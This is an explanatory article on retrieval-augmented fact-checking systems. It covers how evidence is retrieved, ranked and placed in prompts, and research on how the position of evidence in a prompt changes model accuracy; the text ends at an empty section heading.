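# Evidence order and prompt design in retrieval-augmented fact-checking

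## What is a retrieval-augmented fact-checker?

A retrieval-augmented fact-checker is a program that does part of the work of checking whether a public statement is true. It receives a statement, searches the web or a stored collection of documents for relevant text, gives the most useful pieces to a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), and returns the model's judgement. Newspapers check statements before they print them, and organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check statements already in circulation. A single check can take a professional several hours or even days, as *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) points out. Designers generally intend retrieval-augmented fact-checkers to help human checkers. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues,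 2024), a review of 199 papers, describes such systems as decision-support tools and not as autonomous judges of truth.

On 26 October 2020, several news outlets reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Emmanuel Macron's remarks about Islamist terrorism. To check this, a person would look for a statement from Pogba or the French football federation, compare different outlets' reports, and ask which of them was in a position to know. A fact-checking program has to do something similar with its search results.

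### Claims, evidence and verdicts

The statement about Pogba is a claim, meaning a statement that can be checked against evidence. Many statements can't be, such as Guo and colleagues' examples "I woke up at 7 am today", for which nobody could collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful", which is a matter of taste. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), whose paper *Fact Checking* defined the task for researchers in language processing, reviewed 221 statements that journalists had already checked and judged only 106 suitable for a machine to check. They excluded statements such as predictions and claims about causes. The Pogba claim is borderline by that standard because it includes a motive as well as a retirement.

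A claim's meaning also depends on who made it and when. "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" cannot be checked without knowing that the speaker was running for president of Nigeria. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built the dataset *AVeriTeC* from claims that journalists had investigated, and had annotators rewrite such sentences to include the missing name.

Evidence is text from outside the claim that counts for or against it. Ideally, a checker would also assess whether the evidence is reliable. Guo and colleagues observe that most automated systems skip this step and check the claim against Wikipedia or search engine results, treating these as trusted sources. For this reason, they prefer the words "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". A system can correctly report that a newspaper story agrees with a claim and still misinform its user if the story is false.

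A verdict is the label a system gives a claim. A claim is supported when the evidence indicates that it is true and refuted when the evidence contradicts it. When the evidence doesn't settle the question, the verdict is "not enough information" (AVeriTeC has "not enough evidence"), and a system that gives this verdict abstains. Schlichtkrull and colleagues added a fourth label, conflicting evidence, which applies when sources contradict one another and also when a claim is accurate but leaves out something essential. Their example of the second case is "Alice has never lost an election", where Alice has only ever run unopposed.

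The borders between these labels are partly a matter of convention. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), who created the *FEVER* dataset, advised annotators to answer "not enough information" even if they had a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. The AVeriTeC guidelines permit "refuted" for the same claim, on the grounds that Shakira is so well documented that a Canadian connection would have turned up. Both rules are defensible, and a system that becomes slightly stricter about what counts as proof can switch from "refuted" to "not enough information" without misreading any facts.

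### What the model already knows

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The text it is given to continue is the prompt. In a fact-checker, the prompt is a single text containing an instruction, the claim and the retrieved evidence. The verifier is the language model that reads this prompt and returns the verdict. Each short piece of retrieved text is a passage, and the evidence packet is the sequence of passages in the prompt.

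Besides the evidence packet, the verifier always has the facts it learned in training, and it can often answer from these alone. To measure this prior knowledge, researchers give the model claims without evidence and count the correct verdicts. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* with five models from the Llama and Qwen families, allowing only the answers "supports" and "refutes". On FEVEROUS, a set of claims about the contents of Wikipedia, the models got 61 to 64 per cent right from the claim alone and 76 to 82 per cent with the correct evidence in the prompt. On claims about the climate, they got 72 to 83 per cent right without evidence, and adding it raised scores by at most eight points.

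Scores like these somewhat overstate the models' ability. The datasets are older than the models, so the claims and their answers may have been in the training text, a risk that Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge. The largest Llama model, working without evidence on FEVEROUS, also answered "refuted" to most claims, so it recognised 91 per cent of the refuted claims but only 34 per cent of the supported ones.

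A comparison in *ClaimCheck* (2025), a paper on fact-checking with small models, needs the same caution. On 500 AVeriTeC claims, OpenAI's GPT-4o without evidence picked the right one of four verdicts 53.2 per cent of the time. InFact, a complete fact-checking system that runs on the same model and draws on stored web articles, did so 72.4 per cent of the time. The lower figure is weak even for a four-way choice, because 61 per cent of those claims are refuted and a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored higher.

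Retrieval is useful for reasons besides the score. A model whose training text ends in September 2020 has no information about what Pogba did in October. Readers also can't inspect a model's memory, and a model that has to justify its verdict may invent evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that ChatGPT correctly labelled a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens as supported, but defended the verdict with an invented sentence that it attributed to the US Department of Agriculture. With a retrieved passage, a human checker can at least open the source.

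### From claim to verdict

Vlachos and Riedel based their plan for automation on how journalists work. It has four steps: extract the statements to check, turn each into suitable questions, obtain answers from relevant sources, and reach a verdict from the answers. Guo and colleagues describe three stages, with no separate step for the questions. Claim detection picks out the statements worth checking, evidence retrieval finds material on them, and claim verification produces the verdict, preferably with a justification.

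FEVER gave researchers a common way to score retrieval and verification together. The system that Thorne and colleagues published with it retrieved the Wikipedia pages whose wording was closest to the claim, selected the closest sentences from those pages, and passed them to a small model that chose among three labels. Many systems now use a language model in place of the small model but follow the same outline. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, still call this retrieve-then-verify design dominant, although they also mention newer systems in which low verifier confidence can trigger another search.

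Retrieved passages are put in order between the retrieval and verification steps. A search can return any number of documents, but the prompt is a single text, so the passages have to appear in some sequence.

### FEVER and AVeriTeC

Much of the research on automated fact-checking relies on these two datasets, whose claims have very different origins. For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues had annotators write claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and then alter them, for example by negating them, swapping one person or place for another, or making them more general. Annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence then searched Wikipedia and chose a label. The dataset has 185,445 short claims, which test reading and are very different from the claims journalists check. One is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county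 in the USA. Checking it takes two pages, one for the riots' location in Los Angeles County and one for the county's rank.

The 4,568 claims in AVeriTeC come from the published checks of 50 organisations. Schlichtkrull and colleagues sampled 20 of the claims and found that 11 had begun as social media posts. The evidence for each claim is a set of questions, 2.6 on average, with answers from the web. Annotators had to use pages published before the claim, so that a journalist's later article could not reveal the verdict. About 6 per cent of the answers in the development set still come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier. A new annotator then saw only the claim with its questions and answers, and gave a verdict. If this differed from the first annotator's verdict, the claim went through another round of annotation, and if the disagreement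 persisted, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim. They also released a store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim for systems that do not search the live web.

In both datasets, annotators recorded the evidence that they judged sufficient to settle the claim, which is called the gold evidence. Researchers mainly use it to test the verdict step separately from retrieval. If a researcher puts the gold evidence directly into the prompt and the verdict is still wrong, retrieval did not cause the error. Usmanova and colleagues found that verdict accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced retrieved evidence with gold evidence.

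Gold evidence is seldom complete, though. Thorne and colleagues gave one per cent of the FEVER data to expert annotators with no suggested time limit and asked them to find every relevant sentence in Wikipedia. The ordinary annotators had recorded about 72 per cent of the evidence on that fuller list. In AVeriTeC, two annotators were given the same claim about alcohol in South Africa. One looked up the country's rank among African nations, and the other looked up its consumption in litres per person. Either approach may be valid, so the gold evidence for a claim is one sufficient set of evidence, and there may well be others.

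### Two reports about Paul Pogba

The Pogba claim appears in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, where Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a system's sources disagree. The results of a Google search on the claim included reports from the BBC and the Iranian news agency Mehr that take opposite stances. Ge and colleagues regard the BBC as highly credible but note that Mehr carries a warning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets.

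World Soccer Talk's *Pogba to take legal action after 'fake news' France retirement rumours* (2020), a story from the news agency AFP, traces the rumour to reports in the Middle East that the British tabloid The Sun picked up. Alt News' *Paul Pogba did not quit French football team after Pres Macron's remarks*, a fact-check from India, names 195sports.com as one of the outlets that carried the rumour and adds that neither Pogba nor the French federation had made an official statement when the reports came in. Pogba responded the same day with a picture of The Sun's headline under a "fake news" sticker and called the story "100% unfounded", according to Al Arabiya's *Pogba denies UK tabloid report about quitting France team over Macron comments* (2020). The claim is refuted, but for part of that day a search could have returned several reports of a retirement and no denial.

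Suppose a system has retrieved both the BBC report and the Mehr report and can put them in a packet in either order. The words, sources and dates are the same both ways, and the definitions of the verdicts don't mention order. FEVER's annotators had to ask themselves whether the selected sentences gave them strong reason to believe the claim, and a sentence's position doesn't change how strong a reason it gives.

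The original AVeriTeC system classified each piece of evidence separately as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, then applied a fixed rule to reach a verdict, so the order of the evidence made no difference. If some pieces supported the claim and others refuted it, the verdict was always "conflicting evidence". Even with gold evidence, only about one in ten of the claims it marked as conflicting deserved the label. It would have marked the Pogba claim that way too, because it gave the Mehr report as much weight as the BBC's. A language model can in principle do better because it can consider who published each piece. But it receives all the evidence as one text, and no fixed rule guarantees the same verdict if the pieces are reordered.

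## How does the system decide which evidence comes first?

In most retrieval-augmented fact-checkers, search software ranks passages by how well they match the claim. The system keeps the top passages and usually puts them in the prompt in that order, which nobody chose to help the verifier.

Two Czech systems are good examples because their developers have published the details. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) developed one at the University of Ostrava and used it in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* to find which step a fact-checker gets wrong. The other, AIC CTU, comes from the Czech Technical University in Prague and won the 2025 AVeriTeC shared task, a contest in checking real-world claims.

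### Matching words

The Ostrava system runs two searches on the same claim. The first compares words. It puts the claim in lower case, drops common words such as "the", and looks for passages that contain any of the remaining words. For the Pogba claim, the query would be something like "paul pogba quit french national team macron remarks". A passage needs only one of these words to qualify, so a great many do, and which ones the search selects depends mostly on how it ranks them.

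The system ranks passages with a formula called BM25. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) sets out the theory behind it. Each query word found in a passage adds to the passage's score. Rare words add more than common ones, so "Pogba" counts for more than "team". A long passage scores lower than a short one with the same matches, because long texts contain more words of every kind. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a passage of average length, the formula multiplies a word's rarity weight by f × (k + 1) / (f + k), where f is the number of times the word occurs and k is a constant. With k at 0.9, a standard setting, the multiplier is 1 for one occurrence, 1.31 for two and 1.74 for ten, and it never exceeds 1.9.

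Only words from the query add to a text's score. The headline of the Alt News fact-check, "Paul Pogba did not quit French football team after Pres Macron's remarks", shares seven words with the claim. It would score almost exactly the same if it read "did quit" instead of "did not quit".

### Matching meanings

Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate the limits of word matching with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only one content word with the claim, "France", which many irrelevant passages also contain.

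The second search compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the Ostrava system, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does this for every passage in advance and for the claim when it arrives. It then ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the claim, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows in 768-dimensional space. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way. This search can connect "quit the national team" with "retired from international football", but Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) point out in *The Fusion Tax* that it can miss rare terms and identifiers, which word matching handles well. It may not find the passage about Alder either, because a sentence about where a city lies is not very close in meaning to one about a company's founder.

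Which search method works better depends on the claims. Usmanova and colleagues compared AIC CTU's retrieval, which uses embeddings, with TF-IDF, a simpler method related to BM25. On SciFact, a set of claims about biomedical research, AIC CTU recovered 73 per cent of the gold documents in its first five results, while TF-IDF recovered only 22 per cent. On AVeriTeC, TF-IDF did better, with 12.6 per cent against 7.5 per cent for AIC CTU.

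### Combining the two lists

The Ostrava system now has two rankings and needs one. Adding the scores together would make little sense, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and a BM25 score can be many times that. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed a method that ignores the scores and uses only the ranks. For each list in which a passage appears, it receives

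1 / (60 + rank)

and its fused score is the sum. Cormack and colleagues count ranks from one. The Ostrava system counts from zero, as in this example with four invented passages:

| Passage | Rank by words | Rank by embeddings | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 1/60 + 1/65 = 0.03205 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.03226 |
| C | 39 | 39 | 1/99 + 1/99 = 0.02020 |
| D | not in the list | 0 | 1/60 = 0.01667 |

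Passage B comes first, although neither search ranked it first. The margin is tiny. If A had been one place higher in the embedding list, at rank 4, it would have scored 0.03229 and beaten B. The formula also strongly favors passages that both searches return. C, which is fortieth in both lists, finishes ahead of D, which one search ranked first and the other did not return.

Cormack and colleagues chose 60 somewhat arbitrarily, after a pilot experiment in which every constant they tried from 50 to 100 did about equally well. They wanted to keep some weight on passages far down a list and to limit the effect of one search ranking an odd passage first. The constant can still decide the order of individual passages, and any value below 10 would put A before B.

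Rank fusion is now standard. When Chauhan and Agarwal surveyed software documentation in September 2026, it was the recommended method, or the only one, in Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and a fusion tool in the LangChain framework. Combining scores can work better if the software first puts them on a common scale. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) reports that some weighting of the two scores always ranked better than rank fusion in its tests. Chauhan and Agarwal tried three fusion methods on seven document collections. The best, a weighted sum of scores, beat embedding search on average in every collection with their main embedding model. But on 13 to 48 per cent of queries, depending on the collection, it ranked relevant documents lower than the better of the two searches did alone. A working system can't simply use the better search for each query, because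 it can't reliably predict which one that will be.

### Reranking and cutting

Each search in the Ostrava system returns at most 40 candidates. A second model, the reranker, then reads the claim together with each candidate's title and text and gives the pair a single score. This comparison is closer than one based on embeddings, because an embedding model has to condense each passage into numbers before any claim arrives. It is also much slower because the reranker has to run once for every passage, which is practical for 40 candidates but not for the 20.8 million passages in the system's copy of Wikipedia.

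The system sorts the candidates by the reranker's score and drops the fused order. Fusion therefore helps choose the candidates, but the reranker sets their order in the packet. When Pavlíček and colleagues tested the system on small evidence stores, fused search and embedding search alone led to the same passages in the same order for 285 of 293 claims once the reranker had run. This agreement was partly to be expected, because the two stores for Wikipedia claims held only 46 and 52 passages, and 40 candidates cover most of that. Switching the reranker off made more difference. With embedding search on AVeriTeC, the packet held the same passages for 99 of 100 claims with or without the reranker, but their order differed for 31.

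Pavlíček and colleagues justify using rank fusion followed by a reranker by arguing that, for verification, including a passage matters more than ranking it first. This is reasonable for the search step, since the reranker sorts everything again, but it holds for the verifier only if the model uses the eighth passage as much as the first.

The packet holds at most eight passages, with up to 2,400 characters each and 16,000 in total. Eight passages of the maximum length would come to 19,200 characters, so long passages can reach the total limit before the eighth is added. The Wikipedia passages are only two sentences long, so they normally reach the eight-passage limit first.

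A low-ranked passage can therefore be left out of the packet altogether. In tests on the full Wikipedia store, the candidates included complete gold evidence for 57 of 62 claims from FEVER 2.0, a successor to FEVER with deliberately difficult claims. The packet contained it for 55. For AVeriTeC, Pavlíček and colleagues counted the web pages that annotators had cited. Of the 99 claims with cited pages, the candidates covered every cited page for nine and the packet for six. These losses are small next to those of the search itself, although for 60 of the 99 claims at least one cited page was missing from the stored collection.

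### Writing the packet into the prompt

AIC CTU gives its verifier far more text. The system had to comply with contest rules that allowed only open language models and less than a minute per claim (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). In *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, Ullrich and Drchal (2025) attribute their win mainly to the amount of context they supplied. The basic design dates from the previous year's contest, where it took third place (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, 2024).

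The system divides web documents into passages of up to 2,048 characters, finds the 40 whose embeddings are closest to the claim's, and keeps ten. It doesn't simply take the closest ten, because these may say much the same thing, as when dozens of outlets reprint one news agency's story. Instead it picks passages one at a time, and at each step it takes the candidate with the highest value of

0.75 × (similarity to the claim) − 0.25 × (similarity to the most similar passage already picked)

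Suppose the first pick is a report that Pogba has retired. A reprint of that report might have a similarity of 0.80 to the claim and 0.95 to the first pick, which gives it a score of 0.36. An article about Pogba's denial, with similarities of 0.70 and 0.50, scores 0.40, so the system places it second even though it is less similar to the claim.

Each passage then gets back the text that came immediately before and after it in the original document. With these additions the ten sources come to about 60,000 characters, which Ullrich and Drchal equate to 33 standard pages. Almost everything goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. Its parts appear in this order:

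1. An instruction to act as a professional fact-checker, write up to ten questions, answer them from the sources, and rate each of the four possible verdicts from 1 to 5.
2. The sources, each with a number, its web address and its text.
3. The format of the reply, which starts with the questions and answers, continues with the ratings and ends with the verdict.
4. Worked examples from the AVeriTeC training data, with their questions, answers and verdicts. BM25 has a role here, since the system uses it to find training claims that resemble the new one.

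The claim comes after all of this, as the user's message, so the evidence starts near the beginning of the prompt. If the sources keep the order in which the system picked them, Source 1 is the passage most similar to the claim.

Ullrich and colleagues give reasons for some of these choices. They put the verdict at the end of the reply because a language model writes from beginning to end, so the verdict can build on the answers before it. They numbered the sources from 1 because Wikipedia does, and say they did not test whether this improves the results.

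Ullrich and Drchal also reproduce the model's reasoning about a claim from the same dispute as the Pogba rumour. The claim was that France had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 after Imran Khan, then Pakistan's prime minister, criticised Macron. The model discusses sources 1 to 7 in order, then skips to 10. It finds the figures in none of them and answers "refuted", even though it has only described a lack of evidence. The model followed the order of the packet when it examined the sources, but one transcript cannot establish that the numbering caused it to omit 8 and 9.

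Other layouts are just as workable. Singhal, Patwa and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-backed Fact Checking using RAG and Few-Shot In-Context Learning with LLMs*, retrieve three documents, turn the claim into a question, and have a language model extract an answer from each document separately. The verifier receives these answers instead of the documents. For the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening, one of the three answers is "Gardening is not banned in New Zealand." The final prompt contains definitions of the four verdicts, two worked examples, the claim and, at the end, the extracted answers. In AIC CTU's prompt, the reply format, the worked examples and the claim all come after the evidence.

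### Searching more than once

A single search will often miss one of the three passages in the Acme example, so some systems search again. In the simplest version that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, a language model checks whether the packet is sufficient and, if not, identifies the missing fact. Given the passages about Mira, the model can identify Alder's country as the missing fact, and a search for it should find the missing passage.

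The system adds the new results to the pool of earlier candidates instead of appending them to the packet. It then removes duplicates and makes a fresh selection from the whole pool, with the same limits as before. It again compares every passage with the original claim, so the passage about Alder, which was found with a question about Alder, is judged on how well it matches a claim about the founder of Acme. If it is added to a full packet, another passage is dropped. That could be "Mira was born in Alder", which shares only the word "born" with the claim, and losing it would break the chain of evidence in a different place.

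Pavlíček and colleagues mention this risk, and one of their search procedures keeps the passages of a completed chain together to avoid it. Another procedure, which plans up to three questions and then follows up the unanswered ones, does not protect against it. On the full evidence stores, this second procedure changed what the verifier received for about four in five claims. Compared with a single search, it completed the gold evidence for two more FEVER claims and three more FEVER 2.0 claims, but for one claim in each set it lost complete evidence that the single search had delivered.

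Evidence can also be lost when a language model chooses the packet. In the most elaborate procedure, an agent decides which searches to run, which passages to read and which to submit to the verifier. On the full stores, it came across complete gold evidence for 48 FEVER claims and included it in the final packet for 43. For FEVER 2.0, the counts were 50 and 42. For AVeriTeC, it came across all the cited pages for nine claims and kept them for four.

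### Relevance and reliability

All of this sorting is by relevance. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026), which deals with medical questions, observes that standard retrieval methods are not designed to measure factual quality. Neither is the Ostrava system's reranker, ms-marco-MiniLM-L-6-v2. It is named after MS MARCO, a training collection whose labels mark whether a passage is relevant to a query.

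The publisher's identity also has almost no effect on the ranking. The Ostrava reranker scores a passage's title and text. AIC CTU computes its embeddings from the text alone, so the same passage would be equally close to the claim whether it came from a government website or an anonymous blog. The web address appears in the prompt, where the verifier can take it into account, but only after the passages have been ranked.

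Even as measures of relevance, the scores depend heavily on superficial features. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested several embedding models on pairs of passages that differed in only one respect. The models gave higher scores to short passages, to passages that repeated the name in the question or spelled it the same way, and to passages with the relevant sentence at the beginning. Most also scored a passage higher if it contained the answer, but this often had less effect than the other features.

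Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these features. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one passage repeated the game's title and added that it had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, none of the eight retrieval models in the main comparison ranked the passage with the answer higher in more than 8 per cent of cases. They designed the pairs to be as misleading as possible, so the result does not estimate how often retrieval fails in practice, but it shows that a passage that repeats the right name can rank above one that contains the answer.

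For the Pogba claim, these methods would order the BBC and Mehr reports by how closely they match the claim. A story that announces the retirement in the claim's own words could easily come first, but so could a fact-check, because fact-checks generally repeat the claim they deny. A verifier that gives extra weight to the first passage is therefore favouring similar wording, although the ranking is not inherently biased towards falsehood.

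Designers can add a measure of trust. *MIRAGE* (2026), a system for answering questions from sources that may contain misinformation, ranks passages by similarity and separately gives each source a weight based on its web address: 0.90 for Wikipedia, 0.70 for major news organisations such as Reuters and 0.20 for forums. Other commercial addresses get 0.50, so a careful local newspaper and a site that publishes rumours may well receive the same weight.

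## Does accuracy change when the same evidence is moved within the prompt?

Accuracy changes for most of the models that researchers have tested, but the size of the change varies widely. Some small open models lose more than ten points when the evidence moves away from the start of the prompt, while much larger models such as GPT-5.2 lose two or three on simple questions. Most of these tests use questions with short answers. Bernardelle and colleagues instead used claims and verdicts to test open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

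### Lost in the middle

The method goes back to *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu, Lin and colleagues gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with ten, twenty or thirty Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The rest were the passages that a search model rated most relevant among those without the answer. They changed only the position of the passage containing the answer and counted the correct responses at each position. The position effect is the difference in accuracy between positions.

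With twenty passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo got 75.8 per cent of the questions right when the answer was in the first passage, 53.8 per cent when it was in the tenth and 63.2 per cent when it was in the last. It got 56.1 per cent right with no passages, so retrieving the right passage but listing it tenth would have slightly lowered its accuracy.

On a graph, these scores form a U. Researchers call the advantage of putting the evidence first "primacy" and the advantage of putting it last "recency". Even in 2023, not every model showed both. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude-1.3 stayed between 55.9 and 60.1 per cent at all five positions tested. Meta's two larger Llama-2 models produced a U, but the smallest had an advantage only when the evidence came last.

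Adding passages reduced accuracy most when the relevant passage was in the middle of the prompt. When a long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was given thirty passages instead of ten, its accuracy fell from 76.9 to 73.4 per cent with the relevant passage first, while its lowest accuracy at any position fell from 61.0 to 50.5 per cent.

### The same test with claims

Bernardelle and colleagues took about 4,000 claims from each of two datasets, HOVER and FEVEROUS, and all 907 suitable claims from a third, ClimateFEVER. HOVER's claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For each claim, they joined all the gold evidence into one block and inserted it into filler text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. They tested each model on 44 layouts, combining eleven depths for the block, from 0 per cent (the start) to 100 per cent (the end), with four total lengths of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and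 16,384 tokens (words or word fragments).

These lengths are realistic. At roughly four characters per token, the Ostrava system's largest packet is about 4,000 tokens, and AIC CTU's ten sources total about 15,000.

Without any filler, the models scored 53 to 64 per cent on HOVER from the claim alone and 61 to 65 per cent with evidence. The evidence added so little that moving it can't reduce accuracy much. FEVEROUS is more informative because evidence helped much more there. The table gives accuracy on FEVEROUS in per cent. Two numbers in a cell are the lowest and highest scores across the four prompt lengths.

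| Model | Claim only | Evidence, no filler | Evidence at 0% depth | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 76 | 56–70 | 46–53 | 46–60 | 48–59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 82 | 69–75 | 52–63 | 51–65 | 54–65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 81 | 79–80 | 55–69 | 53–66 | 53–65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 82 | 80–84 | 76–83 | 77–82 | 78–83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62 | 82 | 83–84 | 71–83 | 64–83 | 71–82 |

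With the evidence at the very start of the prompt, the last three models were about as accurate as they were with no filler. When the evidence was moved to 70 per cent depth, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by at least 13 points at every prompt length. With 4,000 claims, sampling error is about 1.5 points either way, which is too small to explain the drop.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of moving the evidence depended on prompt length. In 2,048-token prompts, accuracy was 82 to 84 per cent at nearly every depth. In 8,192-token prompts, accuracy was 82, 75, 71 and 64 per cent with the evidence at depths of 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent respectively, and recovered to at least 79 per cent with the evidence at the end. Compared with giving the model only the claim, adding the evidence at 70 per cent depth raised accuracy by 21 points in the shorter prompt and 2 points in the longer one.

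Averaged over all depths, accuracy was generally lower at 8,192 and 16,384 tokens than at 2,048. The two Qwen3 models were exceptions, doing worst at 4,096 tokens and partly recovering at 8,192. Bernardelle and colleagues can only speculate about why.

Qwen3-32B was the steadiest model. Its accuracy on FEVEROUS never fell below 70 per cent, and was lowest when the evidence was at the end of a 4,096-token prompt, where a U-shaped curve would predict a good score. Llama-3.1-70B was steadier than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so size seems to help. But Qwen3-32B was steadier than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which suggests that design and training matter too.

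Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate with evidence halfway through the filler (46 to 53 per cent) than with no evidence (62 per cent). A model that overlooked the evidence and fell back on prior knowledge should still have scored about 62 per cent, so the filler, which was about llamas, may itself have lowered accuracy. Bernardelle and colleagues did not test filler without evidence, so their results can't separate this effect from that of overlooking the evidence.

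The lowest scores came on ClimateFEVER. At 80 per cent depth, Llama-3.1-70B scored 65 per cent in the shortest prompts and 44 per cent in 8,192-token ones, compared with 83 per cent when given only the claim. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B scored 33 per cent at their worst lengths, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The study's other figures imply that about seven in ten of these claims share one label, so a model that almost always gave the rarer verdict would score close to 33 per cent. The two Qwen models may have been doing this rather than missing the passage, but the reported accuracies alone can't confirm it.

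Even Qwen3-32B, the steadiest model, did not always benefit from evidence placed deep in the prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues say it did better on average with evidence than without it at every depth and length. At 80 per cent depth, this holds for FEVEROUS, but on HOVER the model scored 54 to 57 per cent with evidence and 64 per cent from the claim alone. On ClimateFEVER, it scored 70 to 77 per cent with evidence and 82 per cent without it.

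### Not every curve is a U

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, found instead that accuracy fell as the useful passage moved later in the prompt. They tested three open models that read images as well as text, using two datasets of questions about things shown in photographs. Each prompt held one passage with the answer and nine that a search model had ranked highly but that lacked it. In all six combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher with the useful passage first than with it last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 45.2 per cent right with the useful passage first, 32.3 per cent with it in the middle and 28.6 per cent with it last. With twenty passages per prompt, accuracy rose again at the end in only one of the six combinations.

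When Liu, Gu and colleagues removed the photographs from three of the combinations and changed nothing else, the gaps were at least as large, so the photographs were not the cause. The gap was smaller in a bigger model, falling from 16.5 points at 7 billion parameters to 10.5 at 32 billion. It also depended on the questions, since the same three models showed gaps of only 5 to 7 points on the text questions from 2023.

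Many of the errors were answers copied from a wrong passage. When the right passage came last, a model asked who operates Dresden's main railway station named an operator of the Munich underground, copied from the top-ranked wrong passage. That passage was both the first in the prompt and the most similar to the question, so Liu, Gu and colleagues reversed the order of the wrong passages to find out which mattered. The model then took its wrong answer from the first passage, now the least similar, 73 times and from the most similar passage, now ninth, 7 times.

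Other studies disagree about how accuracy varies with the position of the evidence. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) reports a U-shaped curve for models that read images, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with accuracy lowest when the evidence was in the middle. The gap between good and bad positions widened as the number of retrieved charts grew from 3 to 20. *HELMET* (2024) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long prompts, they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start.

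The effect of evidence position depends partly on a model's architecture and training data. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, compared a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with two state-space models, which carry earlier text forward in a compressed running state. All three did better when the answer was at the end than in the middle, but only the transformer also did better when it was at the start, by about 5 points. *LongCrafter* (2026) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on different data. One found the evidence almost perfectly at all five positions tested, while another's success rate fell to about 71 per cent as the evidence moved later.

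The effect of position also depends on the prompt template. When Behera and colleagues switched templates, a transformer's advantage with evidence at the start shrank from 7 points to half a point. Position results from one model and one prompt are therefore a poor guide to where evidence should go in another system.

### Scattered evidence and similar passages

Bernardelle and colleagues always move their evidence as one block, but a real search may put one necessary passage second and another seventh. *MGAL* (2026), a test of how models handle long documents, includes questions that depend on two separate paragraphs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, at 70.4 per cent, when both paragraphs were in the middle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 80.2 per cent in that arrangement and did worst, at 70.7 per cent, with one paragraph at each end of the document. If its accuracy had followed a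 U-shaped curve like the one for single passages, Gemini would have done better with the paragraphs at the ends than in the middle.

Extra evidence doesn't necessarily make up for a bad position. Liu, Gu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 240 questions for which they had two passages containing the answer. With one of these passages in first place, the model got 50.8 per cent right. Adding the other in last place raised this to 53.8 per cent, but the gain could be due to chance. With the two passages in fifth and tenth place, the model got only 41.7 per cent right.

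The llama filler is also unlike anything a search would return. It is much easier to tell apart from evidence about Paul Pogba than a report about his previous injury would be. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested how much the surrounding text matters by moving a school maths problem from the end of a long prompt to the middle. When the surrounding text was unrelated prose, in prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the move changed five models' scores by at most 4 points. When it was other unanswered maths problems, four newer models lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and the prompt length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100 to 68 per cent at 8,000 tokens.

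This experiment moves the task instead of the evidence, and a prompt full of unanswered problems could make it unclear which one to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may be measuring distraction by similar questions as much as position. Each score is also based on only 50 problems. But the contrast is large, and it suggests that a test with irrelevant filler can miss a weakness that appears among similar passages, which are what retrieval supplies.

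### Stronger models

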